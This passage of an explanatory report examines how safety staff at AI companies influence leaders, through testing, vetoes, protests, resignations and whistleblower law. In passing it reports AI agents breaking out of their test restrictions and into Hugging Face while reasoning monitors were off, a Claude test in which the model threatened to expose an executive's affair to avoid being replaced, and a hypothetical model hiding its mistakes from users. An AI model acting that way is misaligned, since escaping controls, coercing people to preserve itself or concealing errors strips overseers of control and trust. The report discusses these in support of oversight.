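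OpenAI's own analysis supports the employees' general point. The systems it uses to check models' reasoning for signs of misconduct were not running on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI calculated that the version it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built that version with the benefit of hindsight, and it isn't public whether the two employees had asked for this kind of monitoring. Even a weaker monitor would have given staff another chance to notice the problem, though on 27 June they received an alert and still let the test continue.

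OpenAI was slightly inconsistent about how much it blamed its staff's response. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

### Which failures would a veto have prevented?

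| What went wrong | Cases | Would a formal veto have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bypassed the review | GPT-4 in India; possibly GPT-4 Turbo | Only if nobody could run the model without approval |
| Leaders heard advice and rejected it | The April 2025 update; the emails about monitoring | Yes, if the people who were worried had held the veto and used it |
| OpenAI reinterpreted a rule | GPT-5.3-Codex | Not if the SAG had held it |
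| Staff did not escalate a warning | The Hugging Face evaluations | Probably not |

GPT-4o's rushed testing is closest to a bypassed review, since the tests took place but were unlikely to change the launch date. A veto would have helped only if its holder had been willing to use it because the evidence was incomplete, even with no sign that the model was dangerous.

The emails about monitoring are the strongest argument for giving a safety team a veto. The employees knew what they wanted, the executives understood the request, and the schedule was the only obstacle. If OpenAI had needed a safety team's approval to run its most capable models without monitoring, the executives would have had to accept a delay or explain to someone senior why they were overriding the team.

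Even with a veto, safety staff might not have blocked the April 2025 update. Few people would stop a launch despite good test results because a model felt slightly off, especially if they expected to need the executives' goodwill later. The right to delay a release for a few days while they investigated a vague concern would have suited the case better. That would probably have been long enough, since users noticed the flattery almost at once.

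In India, the reviewers already had the right to refuse approval, but they needed a way to enforce a refusal, such as keeping the model's weights from Microsoft until they had approved its use. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's leaders and internal advisers agreed with each other, so someone outside the company needed to interpret the rule.

On 27 June the on-call staff may well have had the power to stop the evaluation, since OpenAI was asking them whether to stop it. They did not think it necessary, so a stronger right to stop it would have made no difference. Even though they misjudged the danger, a rule could have worked if it halted any test in which agents broke out of their restrictions and required both alignment and security staff to agree to a restart.

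## How do safety staff persuade leaders?

Most safety staff have no veto, so they have to supply evidence that leaders trust and make the safer choice easy. People who have done this at Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe useful work that few colleagues opposed. They give fewer examples of leaders sacrificing something valuable because a colleague asked.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that authority in a large company is divided among many busy people who each listen to their own advisers. Outsiders, he said, tend to imagine a single decision-maker. A dispute goes to someone more senior only if it is important or the people involved can't agree. Nanda also found that nobody objected to many useful safety measures, but they would happen very late, or never, unless the safety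 team carried them out. He had previously assumed that a company would already be doing anything worth doing.

### Producing test results

A chief executive can't tell by chatting to a new model whether it could help someone break into a bank, so she relies on the staff who test it.

Nanda gave the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. He said this created "a lot of energy and interest" in building defences before a later model became dangerous. He called this a managed crisis, because a threshold set in advance creates the urgency of an emergency before anyone is hurt. He did not name a decision that the test result changed.

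Google DeepMind also tests each model for more ordinary harms, such as helping to write a suicide note or incite violence. Rohin Shah, its head of AGI safety and alignment, told 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in December 2025 that the company won't launch a model if those results are bad enough.

The people who run a test also have to explain what the results mean. Shah asked what anyone was supposed to conclude from a score of 10 out of 12 on a set of hacking challenges. Testers have a good deal of influence if leaders trust their interpretation, but leaders who don't trust it can easily explain away a bad score.

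Some safety staff try to persuade people by making results vivid. In an Anthropic test, its model Claude managed email at a fictional company and threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from replacing it. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people". The intended audience was policymakers, but a dramatic demonstration could persuade executives too. It could also backfire, because a leader who thinks staff staged a scene to alarm her may trust their next result less.

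Testers most often lose influence when they run out of time. OpenAI used to allow months for safety testing but had cut this to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers made a similar complaint in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Shah said that because companies care so much about launch schedules, requiring tests before a launch gives staff a strong incentive to make the tests quick. His team can push for more time, but "it's not an infinite amount".

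Testers can also lose when they have an impression instead of a number, as OpenAI's expert testers did over the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Building a safeguard early

Leaders are more likely to accept a safeguard that already works. Nanda said it was much easier to ask colleagues to accept finished code than to ask for "incredibly busy engineer time" to write it. He listed what the people in charge of a model want to know about a safety technique:

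- whether it solves a problem they care about
- whether it makes the model worse, for example by blocking harmless requests
- how much it adds to the cost of running the model
- how hard it is to install, including how many other teams it affects.

Researchers often overlook the work needed to add a safety technique to a model in use. Anthropic altered a version of Claude so that it kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, and Nanda imagined using the same method to make Gemini more ethical. This would take little extra computation, but engineers would have to change the highly optimised code that runs Gemini, and every other team that uses the code would have to check that nothing had broken. A separate classifier that only reads Gemini's finished answers would meet less resistance.

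Shah gave a similar reason why Gemini itself is hard to change. Google has to produce a single model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as answering quickly and speaking many languages, and a change that improves safety can interfere with any of them. Sometimes staff add a promising set of safety examples to the training data but can't keep it because the model gets worse at something unrelated.

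Starting early worked for Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4, although a written policy had told the staff what they would need.

Early work can fail because the company doesn't yet see a problem. Shah said that Google DeepMind at first "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get around models' restrictions, because its models weren't capable enough for misuse to worry it much. Researchers had taken AI companies' failure to stop jailbreaks as a sign that the models were hard to control. Anyone who offered Google DeepMind a defence then would have struggled to get it adopted, but Shah said the company would use one now.

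Companies can also choose the wrong safeguard because it is convenient. In a later part of his interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said that companies usually fix a safety problem by training the model on more examples of good behaviour. This often works, but he doesn't think it would work for deception. Staff who discover deception shortly before a launch may still use the usual fix, so Nanda wants colleagues to know the alternatives before they need them.

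### Drafting the policy or system card

The person who drafts a policy chooses which questions it covers, and busy colleagues may find it easier to edit the draft than to start again. The same is true of a system card, the report a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Miles Brundage spent six years at OpenAI, finishing as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he wrote that his teams had driven the company's first several system cards and started its external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. This is his own account, but OpenAI has continued to publish system cards since he left.

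Shah uses Google DeepMind's equivalent report to draw attention to particular issues. He included a section on whether people can follow Gemini's written reasoning because a report with the company's name on it works as a "megaphone".

This kind of influence is weak if staff write the document after leaders have made the decision. Shah said that the main purpose of his company's report is to state formally its judgement of a model, more than to give outsiders enough detail to check it. Staff who start drafting after the launch date is fixed may be able to change only how the company describes the risk.

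Drafters also need permission to publish. Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules on what its staff could publish, and he thought some limits were reasonable. But in October 2024 he said the constraints on his own work "have become too much", and gave this as one of his reasons for leaving.

### Having access to a decision-maker

An adviser who regularly talks to a decision-maker can raise a problem before anyone has committed to a plan. Shah described how this works at Google DeepMind. His team's role is "advisory", so if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with its recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. When Shah thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she takes it one level higher and recommends against launching.

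Dragan used to be the company's head of safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the stage that shapes how an already capable model behaves. Colleagues probably take her more seriously because she helps build the product and a delay she recommends would hold up her own work. But her role also gives her a reason to want the launch, and Shah's warning depends on her support at the first step.

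Nanda thinks staff earn this kind of access by being accurate. He recommends becoming a "neutral, trusted technical advisor", which takes a lot of time away from research. He thinks some people in AI safety call everything dangerous because they believe nobody will listen otherwise. He wants his colleagues to say when a fear is exaggerated, so that leaders believe them when it isn't. Nanda describes Shah as very influential and credits this approach, but Shah is his manager, and Nanda gives no example of a decision that Shah changed.

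Safety leaders lose their personal access to executives when they leave. A successor takes over the job and its place in meetings but still has to win the executives' trust. Gizmodo listed a series of departures among OpenAI's safety leaders up to July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and Saachi Jain was about to take over temporarily.

Advisers may also come to share their leaders' views. Brundage wrote that it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that he was sure his own analysis had contained some bias. Nanda said he found it hard to hold a very different view from the people around him, and advised anyone with the same difficulty against joining a company that cared little about safety. Neither said he had softened a recommendation to please anyone, but an adviser whose views had gradually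 shifted might not notice doing so.

### Arguing in documents and meetings

Staff can still make an argument without a test result or a finished safeguard. In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would use its text generator GPT-2 to produce disinformation, so it released the model in stages, starting with a small version. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage was closely involved in the internal discussions about how to release it.

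OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it had much less to lose from caution than it would now. The company later changed its view of the episode, and in 2025 it cited GPT-2 as an example of treating models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Brundage objected publicly that the staged release had been an early case of the gradual approach that OpenAI now favours. Staff can therefore win an argument and later find that leaders no longer treat the decision as a precedent.

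One of the main duties of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is to find places where the company may be making a mistake about safety. Staff probably risk less by criticizing the company when that is their job, although colleagues may discount criticism they expect.

Arguments alone may not change many minds. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their views on safety. Shah remembered that, with only one exception, they answered that AI had become more capable. Seeing GPT-4 had apparently persuaded them more than several years of papers and discussions about the danger. People don't always know what persuaded them, and the survey covered researchers rather than the executives who approve launches, but it suggests that safety staff should show their colleagues a problem whenever they can.

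Leaders can also understand an argument and reject it. Before Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities until they reached a "breaking point", according to Fortune (2024). He ran a prominent research team, so a lack of access to leaders probably doesn't explain why he failed to persuade them.

### How much does trust achieve?

Shah rejects the idea that safety staff need a veto. He told 80,000 Hours that it implies staff and company are adversaries, which he doesn't think is a healthy way to run a company. He would rather people thought of AI companies as apathetic, meaning that they care about safety but can make only a few improvements at a time. He therefore thinks anyone who wants a change should show exactly what to do and why it won't harm the rest of the product.

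A veto also covers few decisions. It might stop a launch, but it doesn't help staff choose what to monitor or which examples to train on. According to Nanda, most people who improve safety at Google DeepMind do research that supports the few senior colleagues who lobby executives. When he left OpenAI, Brundage wrote that working there was among the most impactful things most people could do, and that a company's culture is especially important in AI because regulation determines so little.

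Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is more doubtful. Wiblin told Nanda that, in her view, many technical people join AI companies hoping to influence major decisions, then discover that this takes a specialist's skill at talking to everyone and building consensus, while their research takes up most of their time. Nanda replied that there was "definitely some truth to that".

Other sceptics cite their own experience. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, said its safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. These complaints are serious, but neither Sharma nor Coxon names a particular request that leaders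 refused, so their accounts are hard to compare with Shah's and Nanda's.

The disagreement is partly about how much useful safety work can be done with few resources. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a bad case in which an AI company is in a great hurry and only ten of its employees take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. They have perhaps 3% of its computing power and very little political capital. Anything they introduce must need few resources and stay out of their colleagues' way, or the company will undo it. Shlegeris thought that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially.

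The scenario is invented, but people with experience of AI companies replied to it. One commenter, whom others called Rohin, drew on experience at Google to object that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work unaffected. He guessed that the ten people would get about 0.3% of the computing power, but thought this was enough for some useful work. He could imagine them checking records of how employees had used the company's models, because this would disrupt colleagues only a little. Another commenter thought Shlegeris had greatly overestimated how much influence and money such a group would have.

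Trust seems to help safety staff win measures that need someone's time and attention, but it works much less reliably when leaders have to give up a launch date. The optimists' examples mostly concern requests for time and attention, while emailed requests to OpenAI's executives for better monitoring threatened the schedule and failed. The main exception is the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults also made it a worse product.

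There is less evidence that staff soften their advice to keep their access, though Brundage's and Nanda's remarks show that the pressure exists. Shah said he refuses outsiders' requests for the company to take steps that would only signal its commitment to safety, because they use up resources that could make models safer. This is a good reason, but an adviser who had grown too close to the company might give the same one. To tell whether Shah has, an outsider would need to know which requests he does make of the company and how many of them are unwelcome.

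### A hypothetical request for two more weeks

Suppose an AI company plans to launch a model on Monday. In a few tests, the model has hidden its mistakes from users, and the safety lead wants two more weeks to find out how serious the problem is.

The delay would cost the company $20 million. The extra tests would have a 10% chance of revealing a serious flaw, which staff could fix within the two weeks. If the company launched with the flaw, it would lose $100 million and the public would suffer $300 million of harm.

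On average, waiting saves the company $10 million (10% of $100 million) and the public $30 million. The total of $40 million is twice the $20 million cost of the delay. But a chief executive who considers only the company's losses would launch on Monday, since she would be paying $20 million to save $10 million.

If the lead has a good relationship with her, he may persuade her to give some weight to the public's losses. If she counts them at a fifth of their full value, that adds $6 million to the benefit of waiting.

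The lead might instead have a right of review, which means the company can't launch until he has seen the test results and made a written recommendation. The chief executive may overrule the recommendation. Suppose she would dislike having to defend that decision to the board as much as losing $5 million.

| What the lead has | What waiting is worth to the chief executive | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
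| Neither | $10 million | Launch on Monday |
| Only a good relationship | $10 million + $6 million = $16 million | Launch on Monday |
| Only a right of review | $10 million + $5 million = $15 million | Launch on Monday |
| Both | $10 million + $6 million + $5 million = $21 million | Wait two weeks |

Whether the lead gets the two-week delay depends on its cost. If it cost $12 million, either the relationship or the right of review would be enough. If it cost $30 million, he would fail even with both, and only a veto or an outside rule could secure it.

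The relationship and the right of review also help in ways the table leaves out. A lead on good terms with the chief executive might hear about the launch date months ahead and start testing earlier, or suggest releasing the model to a few customers first. But if he has no right of review, the company can launch while he is on holiday without breaking any rule. A lead with only the right of review can't be left out, but product managers might send him the results on the last afternoon, and the chief executive might assume he is being obstructive. With both, he can negotiate early and put his advice in writing if that fails. He might still ask for one week instead of two because he doesn't want to use up the chief executive's goodwill.

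Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has proposed a minimum testing period for the most advanced models (The Cognitive Revolution, *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*). If the minimum included these two weeks, the safety lead wouldn't have to ask for them, and anyone who wanted to launch on Monday would have to argue for an exception.

Shah would rather avoid the delay by relying on tests of earlier models. He argues that AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly, so the next model is unlikely to leap past the safety margin that alert thresholds provide. Earlier tests could be enough if the lead were worried about the model's ability to help build a weapon. They wouldn't settle the lead's question about hidden mistakes, because Shah also says a model's tendency to behave badly can change a lot between versions, so staff need to test the version they are about to launch.

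## What happens when staff protest together, resign or go public?

Protests by AI company staff have worked best when they asked for something specific that their employer could easily grant. In 2024, for example, OpenAI gave up its power to take shares from former employees who refused to promise not to criticize the company. Protests about the speed of AI development have had a clearer effect on executives' statements than on their companies' actions.

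### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the complaints stop. Hirschman had noticed this on Nigeria's railways. Once customers could use lorries instead, the most demanding ones switched rather than pressing for better trains, and the railways stayed bad.

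A safety adviser who is trying to persuade the chief executive rarely gains much by threatening to resign, because the company can replace one person. Suppose 100 engineers know how to train a company's next model. If one leaves, the other 99 cover the work and the company loses perhaps $2 million. If 60 leave together, nobody can cover for them, and a year's delay might cost $2 billion, or about $33 million for each person who left. People with such scarce skills can also find other jobs quickly, which makes their threat believable.

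Safety staff have less of this power than the engineers who train the models. If OpenAI's evaluators walked out, training could continue, and leaders would have to delay a launch only if they followed the rule requiring the evaluators' reports. Safety staff therefore need allies among the engineers, who may want something else. OpenAI's staff revolt of November 2023, for example, aimed to bring back its chief executive rather than make the company more cautious.

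### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, believing he would lose most of his family's wealth.

Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the terms, including some documents with his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most of them from the promise.

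OpenAI changed its conduct only after the terms became public. The protesters had an unusual advantage, because the terms threatened the savings of every employee, including those with no interest in safety. Dropping the terms also didn't delay any product. Jan Leike made a broader complaint when he left that month, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This time the company's leaders offered reassurances, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

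### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name, but said he had nothing to warn about at the time. The signers asked AI companies to:

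- stop using contracts or the threat of lost equity to prevent criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- promise not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October, and California later required large AI companies to set up anonymous internal channels. The letter may have helped, but when it came out, a Californian bill already contained whistleblower protections. No leading company has publicly accepted the letter's last request. Companies can reasonably object that an employee could wrongly decide the other channels had failed and publish details that help an attacker.

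### Former employees against the restructuring

On 11 April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit to consider a brief opposing the company's plan to leave its nonprofit's control. They included Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell, and most had worked on safety or policy (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Todor Markov, another of the 12, declared that OpenAI had used its charter to attract idealistic staff "while providing no real check" on its growth. He also accused Altman of lying about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was still in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

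Twelve days later, nine former employees and more than 20 other people wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to halt the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

The former employees probably contributed, but the attorneys general had much more power over the outcome. OpenAI needed their cooperation quickly because it had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Delaware's review had begun six months before the letter, so the officials already knew about the plan.

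The letter may still have affected what the attorneys general asked for. Two weeks earlier, a coalition of Californian charities and labour groups had urged the state to stop the plan, mainly so that the nonprofit would get a fair price for its assets. The former employees' letter concentrated on control, which OpenAI conceded in May. The former employees could also describe how OpenAI's leaders had presented the nonprofit's role to staff. But Musk's lawsuit also raised the issue of control, and it is harder to connect the letter to the detailed terms that the attorneys general won in October.

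### The Pentagon contract

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

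OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon anyway. Altman said it contained similar limits, but critics, including some OpenAI employees, thought its wording could allow surveillance that was technically legal. In early March, he announced an amendment ruling out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and admitted the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Objections therefore changed the contract, but customers were also deleting ChatGPT in protest, which gave Altman a commercial reason to act. The amendment met only part of the staff's demand, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal a few days later.

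### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,300 by September. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

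The signers put little pressure on their employers. They did not threaten to stop work, and they addressed their request to the government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement, and OpenAI supported it. However, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI expected the need to slow down to arise "at some point in the future".

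In September, executives' public positions moved further towards slowing AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the industry down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman backed him. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

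The evidence that the July statement changed the companies' conduct is weaker. Nolan attributes training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to it. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by 30 July, two days after the statement came out, Altman had already said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. By the end of August, OpenAI was training a model that it described to reporters as significantly more powerful than Astra.

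Executives may sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to go first. Supporting a law is therefore useful, since the law would bind their competitors too. A company also gives up far less by supporting a law than by holding back a model until the law exists.

### Which protests achieved most?

| Protest | Demand | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Stop threatening vested equity | Leaked documents, bad publicity and anxious employees | OpenAI dropped the threat |
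| Right to Warn, 2024 | Let staff raise concerns, in public if necessary | An open letter | Better internal channels, but no right to go public |
| Restructuring, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | A court brief and a letter to officials who could block the plan | The nonprofit kept control, and the restructuring went ahead |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons | An open letter and lost customers | OpenAI signed, then tightened the wording |
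| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Government help with tools for slowing AI | A statement that executives also supported | Stronger public statements, but no binding limit |

The restructuring is the only case in which a company gave up something of great commercial value, and there the protesters had persuaded officials with formal authority over the plan. None of these campaigns is known to have delayed a model. Staff would find it hard to win a delay by petition, because most employees own shares and benefit from launches, so far fewer of them could threaten to leave than in 2023.

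### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 with a social media post that drew more than 115 million views within days. He left after only four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up that money made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. But his resignation is evidence only of what he feared, which was that the race would force Anthropic to cut corners later. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety.

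Coxon's departure prompted two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic to reply publicly, and they supported much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, said he personally thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team and was also speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

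Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), and chief executives made their calls for a slowdown. Coxon may have affected the timing of those calls, but Pachocki had published his views on the Sunday before the resignation became news, so executives had already begun to change their position.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company's habit of learning by trial and error no longer suited such capable models. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

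OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company had already announced stronger security and monitoring in August, so its reply doesn't show that Robinson's departure changed anything.

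### Should safety staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

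Hirschman's argument, by contrast, suggests that resignations can weaken opposition inside a company. If three of a company's ten safety reviewers would object to a dangerous launch, and all three resign over the current one, the remaining seven may approve the next launch unanimously, which may reassure the chief executive. Something like this could have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half the staff working on the risks of highly capable AI had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about those risks, which may have been both a cause and a result of the departures.

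However, Hirschman also saw why people stay too long. If an organisation could harm everyone, its members can't escape the harm by leaving. They can always tell themselves that they are preventing something worse, and this seems more convincing as the organisation deteriorates. Coxon described a similar fatalism among his former colleagues in a Time interview that Bengio quotes. He said they accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

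Staff who leave can still try to influence AI companies from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator, as he explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thought competition pushed every leading AI company to invest too little in safety. At METR he can examine several companies, but only as closely as they allow.

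Whether resigning helps depends partly on the job. An evaluator whose report leaders need before a launch gives up real influence, and the loss matters more if the replacement asks fewer questions. A researcher whose advice leaders have ignored for a year gives up much less, and may do more good outside the company if they know something specific that the public or a regulator doesn't.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

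Employees who stay and speak up may worry about their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

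Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and said their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

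OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three feared that OpenAI would use the case to end or restrict METR's work. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, but these contracts would not necessarily give the assessors as much access as METR had.

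The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An employee who doesn't know what the company allows staff to share may avoid talking to an outside evaluator at all.

### Who does the law protect?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI company staff who report certain dangers. The state's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported lawbreaking, but much of what worries safety staff doesn't break any law.

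Any employee is now protected when reporting a breach of SB 53, such as a large company's failure to follow its published safety framework or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could cover only a few specialists or extend to everyone who works on information security, and according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court may have to decide.

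The danger must also involve a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have done harm on that scale. An employee who saw the agents' message board in May and wanted to report it as a catastrophic risk would have had to show reasonable cause to fear something much worse than the break-in.

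A covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, according to the statute as published by FindLaw. The press and private evaluators are not on that list.

| What someone does | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|
| A biosecurity evaluator tells the attorney general that a model could help someone start a deadly epidemic | Yes, with reasonable cause |
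| A salesperson reports the same danger, and the company has broken no law | Probably not |
| An engineer tells the attorney general that the company is ignoring its safety framework | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| A contractor who tests models reports the danger | Probably not |
| The evaluator posts the warning on social media or sends it to METR | No |

Legislators removed protections for contractors from SB 53 before it passed, according to a California State Assembly document. AI companies often hire contractors to test models, so the law does not protect some of the people most likely to find a danger.

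Large companies must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform the board every quarter. The board then depends less on what the chief executive chooses to tell it. A central complaint of OpenAI's directors in 2023 was that they had to rely on the chief executive for information. But an employee who uses the channel in good faith might still lack protection if the company discovers their identity and a court decides that they had no reasonable cause for concern.

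If a company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages and ask a court to order it to stop. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. The law also doesn't force executives to act on a warning. It might have protected the two OpenAI employees who emailed about poor monitoring, but the executives could still have rejected their advice.

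A lawsuit may show how well Californian law protects AI staff. A former xAI engineer says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His concerns included discriminatory bias, which falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

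Other laws fill some of the gaps. New York's general whistleblower law extends to contractors and to dangers that threaten even one person. Since August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers employees, contractors and their relatives, and protects some disclosures to the public, such as those made after the authorities failed to act on a report. In the United States, federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company's shares began trading in November. It would cover an employee who told the federal securities regulator that they believed the company had misled investors about a model's dangers.

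## How easily can a company remove safety teams and rewrite its rules?

A company can close a safety team with a memo. OpenAI has closed at least three teams that worked on safety or on its mission, and it disputes reports that it closed a fourth. Changing a published safety framework takes more effort, but Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its promise to pause. California and the European Union can now penalise companies that break their own published rules, though the companies still write most of those rules.

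### The Superalignment team and its 20%

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

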